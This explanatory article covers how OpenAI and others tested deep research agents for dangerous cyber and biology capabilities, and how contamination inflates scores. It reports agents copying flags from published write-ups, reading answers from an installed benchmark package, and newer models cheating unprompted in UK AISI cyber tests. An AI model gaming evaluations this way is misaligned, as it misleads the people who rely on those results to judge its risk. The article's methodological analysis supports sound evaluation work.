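# Dangerous-capability findings in system cards for deep research agents

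## What deep research agents are and how their dangers are rated

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans a search, reads many sources over minutes or longer, and writes a cited report. OpenAI launched one called "deep research" in February 2025. A user might ask it to analyze competing streaming services and return later to a finished report.

Developers build such an agent from a base model, a general language model that can answer many questions from its training alone. When they release a model or product, they often publish a system card, a safety report with their test results. Some of the tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the system could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer systems, or sway opinion on a large scale. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning how much better a person or model does at a hazardous task with a tool than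 without it.

Research agents make uplift harder to measure. Some of the knowledge relevant to these harms is public but scattered across papers, manuals and websites. An agent that collects and combines it might add real danger, or it might add little, since anyone can use a search engine and the base model has already seen much of the same text. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a similar worry about privacy, which is that a person's address, interests and family ties may reveal little separately but a great deal together. It is much harder to find out whether hazardous science works the same way.

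### From question to report

The agent plans how to find what the user asked for. It then queries a search engine, opens and scrolls through pages, and reads text, images and PDFs. It adjusts its next steps to what it finds. If one approach fails, it tries another, and it may start a new line of searching after an unexpected result. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), this process takes 5 to 30 minutes and can draw on hundreds of online sources.

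If a question requires a calculation or graph, the agent writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet connection of its own. While the agent works, a sidebar shows the user a summary of its steps, with a smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, condensing the agent's reasoning. The agent then writes a report that cites specific sentences or passages from its sources.

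The current product gives the user more control over this process. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit a proposed plan before the search begins and interrupt the run to change the focus or the permitted sources. The agent can also read the user's files and connected apps.

OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that the agent solved more expert-level tasks when it was allowed to make more tool calls. A safety test that cuts the agent off early will therefore understate what it can do. The company also warned that the agent sometimes invents facts, struggles to distinguish authoritative information from rumour, and conveys its uncertainty badly. An expert could catch many of these errors, but a novice attempting something dangerous would be less able to, and an average accuracy score does not capture that difference.

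### How OpenAI trained it

The first deep research agent ran on an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI trained this model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

OpenAI trained the model on new datasets of browsing tasks. Some tasks had a single correct answer, which made them easy to grade. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. Another reasoning model graded each response against the correct answer or the rubric. The training was "end-to-end", meaning that it covered the whole sequence of searching, reading and writing rather than each skill separately. OpenAI says this taught the model how to browse (search,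 click, scroll and interpret files) and how to reason through many websites and synthesise what they contain.

OpenAI also added safety training, using data it had used for o1, an earlier reasoning model, and new examples specific to browsing.

### How a rating came about in February 2025

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. When deep research came out, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in force and covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, the ability of a model to act, acquire resources and improve itself without human direction. Each category had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the boundary between Medium and High mattered most in practice.

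| Category | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by a more than twofold saving of time | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended systems without human intervention, or carries out such an operation from a detailed strategy |
| CBRN | Meaningfully improves the ability of existing experts to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat |
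| Persuasion | Matches typical human-written content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | Matches a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in simple settings | Does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |

In the CBRN category, a model stayed at Low if its information was about as useful as existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. To reach Medium, therefore, a research agent had to offer more than a person could get by searching. OpenAI described all its thresholds from Medium upwards as speculative and expected to revise them.

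OpenAI's Preparedness team ran "indicator" tests, whose scores suggest a model's level of risk on this scale. The results went to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company. If a score met a threshold, or looked close to it, the group analysed the data further and then decided on a level. Outside readers of the card cannot recompute the rating because the group did not use a formula to derive it from the scores.

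OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after safety measures was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below. The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium in all four categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

### The new threshold for biology

On 15 April 2025, seven weeks after the card, OpenAI replaced the beta edition of its *Preparedness Framework* with version 2 (OpenAI, 2025). Under version 2, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices, meaning people with some basic training in a relevant technical field, make a biological or chemical threat that is already known. This assistance is judged against what a person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

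Part of this was old, since the beta edition had already put help for people with basic training at High, and the February card had summarised the threshold as meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. But the beta edition also counted a novel threat developed by an expert as High, whereas version 2 mentions only highly dangerous novel threats, and only at the Critical level. The 2021 baseline was also new. It includes search engines and online journals but excludes ChatGPT, which did not yet exist, so help already available from another modern chatbot still counts towards the threshold.

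That baseline suits a policy meant to track the total danger from AI, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to how much danger searching adds. If a base model already gave a novice a great deal of help and web access added almost nothing, the agent would still be rated High, because the baseline predates both.

Version 2 also dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work, and moved persuasion out of the framework. Under the new release rule, described in OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may deploy a system with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The beta rule applied to a score that already accounted for safety measures, but under version 2 OpenAI judges the capability first and the safeguards separately.

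This change matters when comparing the deep research card with the one for ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI released in July 2025 that can operate websites as well as read them. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition. Deep research's Medium rating and ChatGPT agent's High rating were therefore given under different editions of the policy, so the difference between them does not measure growth in a single quantity.

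### Which versions OpenAI tested

A model with safety training will often refuse hazardous questions, and if it scores zero because it refused, the tester doesn't learn what it knows. OpenAI therefore tested two versions of deep research. The pre-mitigation model was a research version that lacked the final safety training and was never released. The post-mitigation model was the one users received. Later documents use "helpful-only" for a version trained to answer without refusing.

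The pre-mitigation score is the better measure of capability, because a determined user might find a jailbreak, a way of getting past the refusals. The post-mitigation score is closer to what an ordinary user would get. The gap between them is only a rough guide to the effect of safety training, since the pre-mitigation model had gone through a different post-training procedure. In the hacking tests, OpenAI also adjusted the pre-mitigation model's settings and tools to improve its results without browsing, but did not do so for the runs with browsing. Comparing that model's scores with and without browsing therefore measures the effect of these adjustments as well as that of browsing.

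OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the models can do, because testers try a limited number of prompts, tools and training methods in a limited time, and users may discover better ones after release. More fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps) could each bring out abilities that the tests missed. There are also skills that nobody yet knows how to grade.

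This is a sound argument about elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, but it doesn't mean that every score underestimates the skill in question. An agent with web access can sometimes look up the answers to a published test, and this contamination raises its score. The warning that scores are lower bounds therefore has to be weighed against the risk of contamination for each test.

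OpenAI computed its 95% confidence intervals for pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, by resampling the model's attempts at each problem while keeping the set of problems fixed. The intervals show how much the score would vary if the same model tried the same problems again. They leave out the variation from using a different set of problems, which can be the larger source of error on a small test, as OpenAI notes.

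### Four meanings of extra uplift

A claim that a research agent provides "extra" uplift needs a comparison, and the cards and frameworks suggest four.

The February card most often compares the agent with older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. This comparison shows how far the newest product has moved beyond its predecessors, but not why. As a harmless example, OpenAI's launch announcement reports that the model behind deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, while o1 scored 9.1%. The newer system had a stronger base model, extra training in browsing, a live web connection and Python, and any of these may have contributed to the gap.

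**The agent against its own base model.** Here the underlying model stays the same, and the difference comes from everything OpenAI did to turn it into an agent. For the question of whether research ability adds danger, this would be the most informative test of the models themselves. But early o3 without the browsing training does not appear among the February card's comparison models. By July OpenAI had released o3, and the ChatGPT agent card uses it as a reference point, with attention to whether o3 could browse as well. That detail can decide the result. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent answered 91.4% correctly and o3 with browsing answered 95.4%, so the newer agent had no advantage over a relative with the same access to the web. (OpenAI attributed some of the deficit to flaws in the grading that the agent's more thorough research had exposed.)

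**The agent against itself with browsing off.** The score with web access minus the score without it is the browsing difference. It is cheap to measure, and because both runs use the same model, it isolates live retrieval, provided that testers hold the other settings constant. Browsing training is a different matter. That training changed the model's internal parameters, and they stay changed when the tester disconnects the browser. Write *S*(agent, on) for the agent's score with browsing, *S*(agent, off) for its score without, and *S*(base, off) for the score of the base model without browsing. Then:

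*S*(agent, on) − *S*(base, off) = [*S*(agent, on) − *S*(agent, off)] + [*S*(agent, off) − *S*(base, off)]

The left side is the total gain from turning the base model into an agent with a browser. The first term on the right is the browsing difference, and the second is the effect of training. The February card gives the browsing difference for several tests, but nobody can calculate the effect of training from it without scores for early o3. If browsing practice made the model better at breaking down a question or reconciling conflicting evidence, the score with browsing off already includes those gains.

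The browsing difference can mislead even as a measure of retrieval. Part of the scientific literature was probably in the base model's training data, so the difference may be small because the model already knew the relevant papers, even if those papers were useful. OpenAI also filters some sensitive CBRN material out of its training data, and the model could recover some of that material by browsing. But OpenAI trained deep research to rely on search, so the model may do unusually badly without it, which would make the difference look too large.

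Comparing a person using the agent with a person using a search engine comes closest to what the framework's biology thresholds describe, which is what novices and experts can do with help. A model may answer hard laboratory questions well and still be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask or cannot carry out the answer at the bench. It may also save an experienced person weeks of reading while barely improving their final answer. Only a trial with human participants can measure these effects. In all six biology tests that the February card describes in detail, the model answers questions by itself, so the Safety Advisory Group had to judge how far the scores would apply to people using the model.

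### Products and cards by date

OpenAI has changed the model behind "deep research" but kept the name, so the scores in the February 2025 card describe an agent built on early o3, not the one ChatGPT users have now. Version 2 of the framework applies to a new or updated deployment only if there is a plausible chance that it will reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. A change of model therefore does not always require new tests.

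- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the beta edition of the Preparedness Framework.
- **2 February 2025:** OpenAI launches deep research for subscribers to its Pro plan. A day later it announces the Medium rating and promises a system card when access widens.
- **25 February 2025:** OpenAI publishes the system card and opens deep research to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan.
- **15 April 2025:** Version 2 of the framework replaces the beta edition.
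- **24 April 2025:** OpenAI adds a lightweight version of deep research that runs on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model.
- **17 July 2025:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with Operator, its earlier agent for using websites, and publishes the system card the same day.
- **10 February 2026:** OpenAI updates deep research with editable plans and searches restricted to chosen sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* do not name the model in the entry for that day. The name comes from an OpenAI post on X, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports.
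- **26 March 2026:** The date that OpenAI set for removing the legacy deep research mode.
- **9 September 2026:** OpenAI brings deep research to ChatGPT Work and to Codex, its coding agent. The help page now attributes the feature to "the latest models" and names none.

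## Cybersecurity tests, and how looking up answers inflated the scores

OpenAI based deep research's Medium rating in cybersecurity on one kind of test, the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the solver must recover a hidden string, called a flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Many people who compete in CTFs later publish write-ups explaining their solutions. An agent with web access can find these write-ups, as deep research often did in February 2025.

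### The test and the Medium rating

For the Deep Research card, OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges that involved attacking running programs or web applications, analysing compiled code, or breaking cryptography. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels by the skill they demanded. All the collegiate and professional challenges, and most of the high-school ones, required linking at least two exploitation steps, so copying a textbook example was not enough.

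The model could run commands in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common hacking tools. It made 16 attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI reported pass@12, the share of challenges the model solved in at least one of 12 attempts. For the runs without browsing, staff checked that every challenge was still solvable offline and downloaded the necessary software packages in advance.

Pass@12 is a generous measure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹², so a challenge that the model solves one time in ten has about a 72% chance of counting as solved. The measure suits a test of dangerous capability, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. But it also magnifies contamination, because finding the flag online in a single attempt is enough for the challenge to count as solved.

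The scores below are for the released, post-mitigation model. The last two columns show pass@1, from single attempts.

| Level | Pass@12, no browsing | Pass@12, browsing | Pass@1, browsing, all attempts | Pass@1, browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

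The agent's scores without browsing already met OpenAI's indicator threshold for Medium, the level at which a model makes attackers much more productive. On collegiate challenges, the agent scored nearly three times as high as o1 even without the web. (OpenAI took o1's score from an earlier card with a slightly older set of challenges, and warned that it might be an underestimate.)

Contamination through browsing therefore cannot explain the Medium rating. It did not hide a High rating either, because the agent fell short of that threshold even when OpenAI counted every contaminated success as genuine. But it did inflate the apparent benefit of browsing, which seemed to raise scores on collegiate challenges by 36 percentage points.

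### Removing the looked-up answers

OpenAI found many attempts with browsing in which the model got crucial steps or complete flags from write-ups of the same challenge. In the plainest cases, the model opened a published solution and copied the flag. In others, it came across part of a write-up, or the challenge's source code, without searching for the solution. Sometimes it searched for the solution but found only write-ups of different challenges. OpenAI did not count that as contamination, which seems right, since someone facing a new challenge could read those write-ups too.

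OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or flags and recalculated the scores. It switched to pass@1 because some challenges no longer had twelve valid attempts. Filtering lowered the high-school score by 3.8 points, the collegiate score by 17.8 and the professional score by 11.9, or 40% of the professional score. The remaining scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the model "may not be meaningfully improving its cyber capabilities by browsing" and that contamination was the main source of the apparent gain.

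This is good evidence that much of the agent's raw gain came from finding solutions to the challenges it was attempting. It is weaker evidence that browsing adds nothing, because the filter gives the right answer only if finding a hint is unrelated to how the attempt would have gone without it.

Discarding the attempts in which a model looked up the answer can still leave an inflated score if the model searches only when it is stuck. Suppose a model solves a challenge unaided in 8 of 16 attempts. If it can browse, finds the write-up in a random half of its attempts, and always succeeds when it does, it will solve about 12 of 16. Discarding the 8 contaminated attempts leaves about 4 successes in 8, or 50%, which is correct. But if the model searches only when it is stuck, it solves 8 attempts by itself and looks up the answer in the other 8. Discarding those 8 removes all the attempts that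 would have failed, so the filtered score is 100%.

Discarding attempts in which the model found a hint can also make the remaining score too low. The model may search well in the same attempts in which it works well generally, and some of those would have succeeded without the hint. Discarding them could therefore conceal a real benefit from browsing. The published scores don't show whether this error or the opposite one was larger.

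Filtering also changes the mix of challenges. Popular challenges probably have more write-ups and so lose more attempts, and a challenge drops out if every attempt at it was contaminated. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to adjust the no-browsing scores to reflect the same mix, and it does not describe doing so. The sample is also small. There are a little over 100 challenges across three levels, or a few dozen per level, and filtering leaves fewer attempts at each, so a real gain of several points could fall within the margin of error.

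### When looking something up is a real skill

An attacker can use a published exploit against a known flaw in software that its owner has not updated, so finding the right exploit quickly is a useful ability. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) says that human players in the competitions usually begin a challenge by searching for similar vulnerabilities and techniques, and that nobody considers this cheating.

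CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the evaluator didn't intend it to use and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting the evaluation imitates. By that standard, copying a flag is always contamination, because no real target has its secret posted online. Following the steps in a write-up is contamination if the challenge stands in for a new flaw, but fairly close to ordinary practice if it stands in for a documented one.

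OpenAI's filter removed both hints and flags, and the card does not give separate counts. The filtered scores therefore measure how much browsing helps with new flaws better than with documented ones, where they probably understate the benefit.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

In the February card, OpenAI said it was investing in blocking the model from sites that contain answers, building classifiers to measure how much contamination affects the results, and writing new, uncontaminated tests. Later research by others gives some idea of how well each remedy might work.

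Blocking is difficult because answers turn up in unexpected places. Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, an existing hacking agent, and ran it on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection drawn from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The agent solved 12.59% without search and 24.07% with it. In the logs, the researchers found 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying the flag and 8 by using a write-up. A list of banned write-up sites would not have stopped the agent in one run, where it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and read the answer from it.

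Those percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540, if they average over the study's three language models. The gain of 62 solves is smaller than the number of attempts to cheat, so copying could account for most or all of it. This broadly agrees with OpenAI's finding, although the study's agents were much weaker and had instructions to start each challenge with a web search.

Answers can also leak without the internet. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file of Cybench, another set of CTF challenges.

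A classifier can catch leaks after the fact, but it will miss some. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the pages an agent had opened gave away the answer. Measured against human labels on one medical test, the model caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. If OpenAI's review missed a similar share, some successes that came from looking up the answer remained in the filtered scores, which would make browsing look more useful than it was.

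Unpublished challenges avoid these problems until someone publishes the answers. Lee and colleagues entered their agents in five live competitions in 2025, before any solutions were available. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in the older benchmark. Some of that gap may be because the live challenges were harder.

The older benchmark may also have been easier because the models had seen solutions during training, and disconnecting the browser does not remove that kind of contamination. To check for it, the researchers told the original agent, which had no search tool, to rely on its own reasoning and not on prior knowledge of the challenge. Its success rate across two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop suggests contamination, but the instruction not to use "pre-trained knowledge" could also have discouraged the models from applying legitimate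 security knowledge.

### How often agents find the answers

The rate depends heavily on the agent and the test. In late 2025, CAISI searched its own logs with an automated transcript reviewer and had people check the successful cases the reviewer flagged. On Cybench's 40 challenges, it found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge with an online solution and one of o3 doing so. It found none for the other models it checked, including DeepSeek's R1 and several versions of Claude. These were all general models with a command line, not dedicated research agents, and the automated reviewer may have missed cases.

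The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded higher rates of cheating by newer models in its cyber tests. The Decoder reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, though nobody had prompted the models to cheat. These percentages include all forms of cheating, not just looking up answers online.

Wang and colleagues studied deep research agents themselves, but on medical questions instead of hacking. They distinguished between search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its context, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only the last kind reliably helped the agents. On MedQA, which consists of medical licensing questions, Alibaba's open agent Tongyi DeepResearch gave the correct answer 7.69% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 89.74% just after.

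How often agents found leaked answers varied widely between tests. Tongyi found them for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, but for only about 1% in MedXpertQA, a newer and harder set. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks had little room to raise its score.

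Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percentage points. The 4-point figure comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi scored 24.83% on the full set and 20.78% on the 77 questions where its search results showed no trace of a benchmark. This is weak evidence for a precise estimate, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could explain at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may come from the two groups of questions differing in difficulty.

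The same study also tested Tongyi's base model, which allows a comparison that OpenAI's February card lacks. On MedXpertQA, the base model scored 21.80%, the agent without search scored 28.45%, and the agent with search scored 40.61%. Turning the base model into an agent added about 7 points, and live search added another 12. The agent found leaked answers to 23 of the 2,450 questions, which could account for less than 1 of those 12 points.

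Searching can therefore produce a large gain with very little copying, at least on questions that depend on published facts. In a CTF, the solver has to break into a particular system, and general reading may help less with that when the write-up for that system is unavailable. So the small filtered gain in cybersecurity is a poor basis for predicting how much search helps in biology.

### From single challenges to simulated networks

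Even a CTF score that isn't inflated by looked-up answers is limited evidence that a model could attack a real organisation. OpenAI explained why in the February card. A CTF sets one well-defined task, with a hint, in an environment with little or no risk. The path to the solution is linear, and the solver knows there is a vulnerability to find. A real attacker has to decide which of many apparent weaknesses deserve attention, and must link several vulnerabilities over a long sequence of actions while evading defences. Because of these differences, OpenAI did not believe that releasing deep research posed a significant risk to the general public.

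OpenAI also said it would build a cyber range, an emulated network where a model can attempt a whole operation. The ChatGPT agent card of July 2025 includes results from two cyber range scenarios and a revised set of CTFs.

For the new CTF set, OpenAI added more recent challenges and removed ones that were trivial or did not test meaningful skills. Models score roughly 30–50% lower on it, so the agent's results are not directly comparable with those from February. OpenAI instead re-ran o3 and o4-mini on the new set and focused on runs without browsing, so no model could look up a solution. With twelve attempts per challenge, ChatGPT agent did slightly better than the older models at the collegiate level and slightly worse at the other two levels.

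The more realistic of the two range scenarios emulated the network of a small online retailer, with several connected systems and sensitive data as the final target. The other had only two machines and was closer to a CTF. OpenAI ran each in three ways:

- **Unaided:** the model received the goal and a key to log in to the first machine.
- **With hints:** it also received a rough plan.
- **With solver code:** it received part of a working solution.

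OpenAI made 30 attempts at the retailer scenario in each condition and 16 at the smaller one. No model completed either scenario unaided or with hints, even when OpenAI required only one success in twelve attempts. With solver code, ChatGPT agent, o3 and o4-mini all completed both with high accuracy, again without browsing.

Because the scores bunched at zero and near the top, OpenAI also tracked intermediate milestones. In the retailer scenario, unaided models found some of the servers but got little further. ChatGPT agent reached one milestone more often than the other models, which OpenAI attributed to guesswork. In the smaller scenario, when unaided, it got slightly further than o3 but not as far as o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that some important steps were too hard to detect automatically, so the milestones are only a rough measure. OpenAI judged the agent's cyber capability comparable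 to o3's and below the High threshold.

In February, OpenAI tested one agent with and without the web, and most of the difference disappeared once it removed the looked-up answers. In July, it compared ChatGPT agent with o3, a close relative, and left the web out. Training ChatGPT agent to research and operate websites apparently did not make it a better hacker. The two cards give little sign that live search or agent training added much to cyber capability in 2025. But they describe different agents on different tests, and the unaided tasks on the cyber ranges were too hard to separate the models properly. OpenAI removed one source of contamination from the July results by turning the browser off, but this also meant it could not test whether searching helps when the agent doesn't look up the answers.

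### The Critical ratings of 2026

Base models improved quickly after that. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical, the level above High. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, when it also published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both are also rated Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

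A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Undiscovered flaws have no published write-ups, so a rating at this level should depend much less on the retrieval that inflated the February scores.

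The change is also visible on cyber ranges. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, tests whether a model can mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 runs with its safeguards switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Sixteen months before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, ChatGPT agent had failed to finish a two-machine exercise even with hints.

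CTFs no longer contribute to the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired them because scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. OpenAI replaced them with tests that are closer to professional vulnerability research, but these had a different contamination problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different published one that it remembered from its training, without needing to search for it.

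OpenAI therefore built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Several other tests also make looking up an answer difficult or impossible:

| Test | How it limits lookups | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
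| SRE-Bench, analysis of compiled programs | The programs are private | 99.2% in at least one of four attempts | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, attacks on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | All but one of the flaws were previously unknown | 10 of 22 targets | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real software and hardware | No public internet access | 86 of 226 challenges | 34 of 226 |

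ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing challenges, also ran offline, and GPT-6 Astra again outperformed its predecessor. The steep rise in cyber capability therefore did not depend on live browsing. A research agent built on such a model could have most of these skills even without web access.

Browsing could still have affected the rating. Irregular, the security company that ran FrontierCyber, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and hardened targets are central to the definition of Critical. The most direct evidence on them comes from OpenAI's own expert-led assessments, in which GPT-6 Astra had web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised the runs for safety but offered no ideas or direction.

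The model broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. It also gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In both cases, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws, so it cannot have copied a finished solution. It could still have read technical documentation or earlier research on similar flaws, a legitimate use of search that the 2025 tests did not measure. OpenAI reports no matching runs without the web, so we don't know how much browsing contributed to these results.

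## Biology tests of Deep Research, with and without browsing

Browsing might help more with biology than with hacking, because an agent can learn from related papers and manuals without finding the exact answer to a test question. In February 2025, OpenAI tested deep research on six sets of biology questions and commented on the effect of browsing for five. Where it gave a number, browsing raised the score by 1 to 4 percentage points.

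In the table, a median baseline is the score of a typical individual expert, and a consensus baseline is the score of the experts' combined answers.

| Test and author | Format | Held out? | Human baseline | Deep research's score | Gain from browsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form threat questions (OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific) | Long written answers | Not stated | None given | Above 20% at every stage, pre-mitigation, no browsing | Not given |
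| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio) | 350 multiple-choice questions | Yes | 40% (average) | 62% pre-mitigation, 55% post-mitigation, both with browsing | Positive, no number in the text |
| BioLP-Bench (outside researcher) | 800 short-answer questions | No | 38.4% (average) | Above the human baseline | 2 points |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI) | 108 short-answer questions | No, the multiple-choice original is public | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | 28% with browsing, 27% without | 1 point |
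| Tacit knowledge (OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific) | Multiple choice, number not given | Yes | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | 72% with browsing, 68% without | 4 points |
| WMDP Biology (outside researchers) | 1,520 multiple-choice questions | No | None given | 90% with browsing | 3 points |

None of the six sets is about chemistry. OpenAI ran four more sets for context, including chemistry questions from WMDP, but did not publish the scores for those four.

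### Questions about creating a threat

The long-form questions come closest to measuring the danger that the Preparedness Framework tracks. They ask for protocols, planning and practical know-how at five stages of making a biological threat, from ideation to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that has worked with dangerous biological agents in national security settings. An older model, o1-preview, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's.

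Without browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20% at every stage. This improved on the results in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), where every model did poorly at ideation. The post-mitigation model refused and scored zero on the stages that involve physical work.

A score of 20% is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's o1-preview tests, cites figures from an earlier system card. On long-form biology questions of this kind, novices with only the internet scored 20–30% and experts with the internet scored 30–50%. OpenAI may have changed the questions or grading since then.

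OpenAI concluded that its pre-mitigation models seemed able to synthesise information relevant to biological threats. But the scores it quotes come from runs without a browser, so the models were combining information they had learned in training. OpenAI did not report how much browsing added to the scores on this test, where that comparison would have mattered most.

### Troubleshooting laboratory work

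SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the 350 virology questions, which use text and images and ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The questions are held out, so the agent could not look up the answers, but browsing still raised its score. OpenAI says the model found useful information online but no solutions to the specific questions. This is the best evidence in the February card that live search can improve a model's understanding of risky biology.

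The size of that benefit is less clear. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that o1 scored 59% on 350 SecureBio virology questions, without mentioning any web access. With browsing, deep research scored 62% in its pre-mitigation version and 55% in its released version. If browsing helped the released version, that version would have scored below 55% without it, even further behind o1. Training deep research to rely on search may have lowered its scores without browsing, which would make browsing look more helpful than it is.

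The human comparison also depends on the set of questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative about real danger than ProtocolQA or WMDP, because it targets practical know-how. They report that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on it, compared with 40% for the human baseline on OpenAI's set, so scores on the two are not interchangeable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the test, but only the 107 questions that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. SecureBio has reported that one pre-release model scored 52.0% on a 322-question version, higher than any human expert in the comparison.

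BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA both test whether a model can find and fix errors in laboratory protocols, but deep research outperformed experts only on BioLP-Bench. OpenAI found that o3-mini and every later model beat that test's expert baseline of 38.4%. On ProtocolQA, the best model score was 28%, while the median expert scored 42%.

Part of the explanation may be who the experts were. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience for the ProtocolQA baseline. In a comment on *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, the creator of BioLP-Bench says that its baseline used graduate students because of a lack of money. The creator also points out that models scored much lower on BioLP-Bench than on the original ProtocolQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1% compared with 48%, and GPT-4o scored 17% compared with 53%. The creator worries that the tests may not measure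 what people think they do.

Browsing added 2 points to the BioLP-Bench score of the released, post-mitigation agent. It did not improve the pre-mitigation model's score, since OpenAI reports that the two best performers were the pre-mitigation model without browsing and the post-mitigation model with it. OpenAI considers the benchmark contaminated because its questions are public, but argues that browsing made too little difference to suggest the model was finding hints online. That argument is reasonable for live lookups, but it doesn't address whether the model memorised answers in training.

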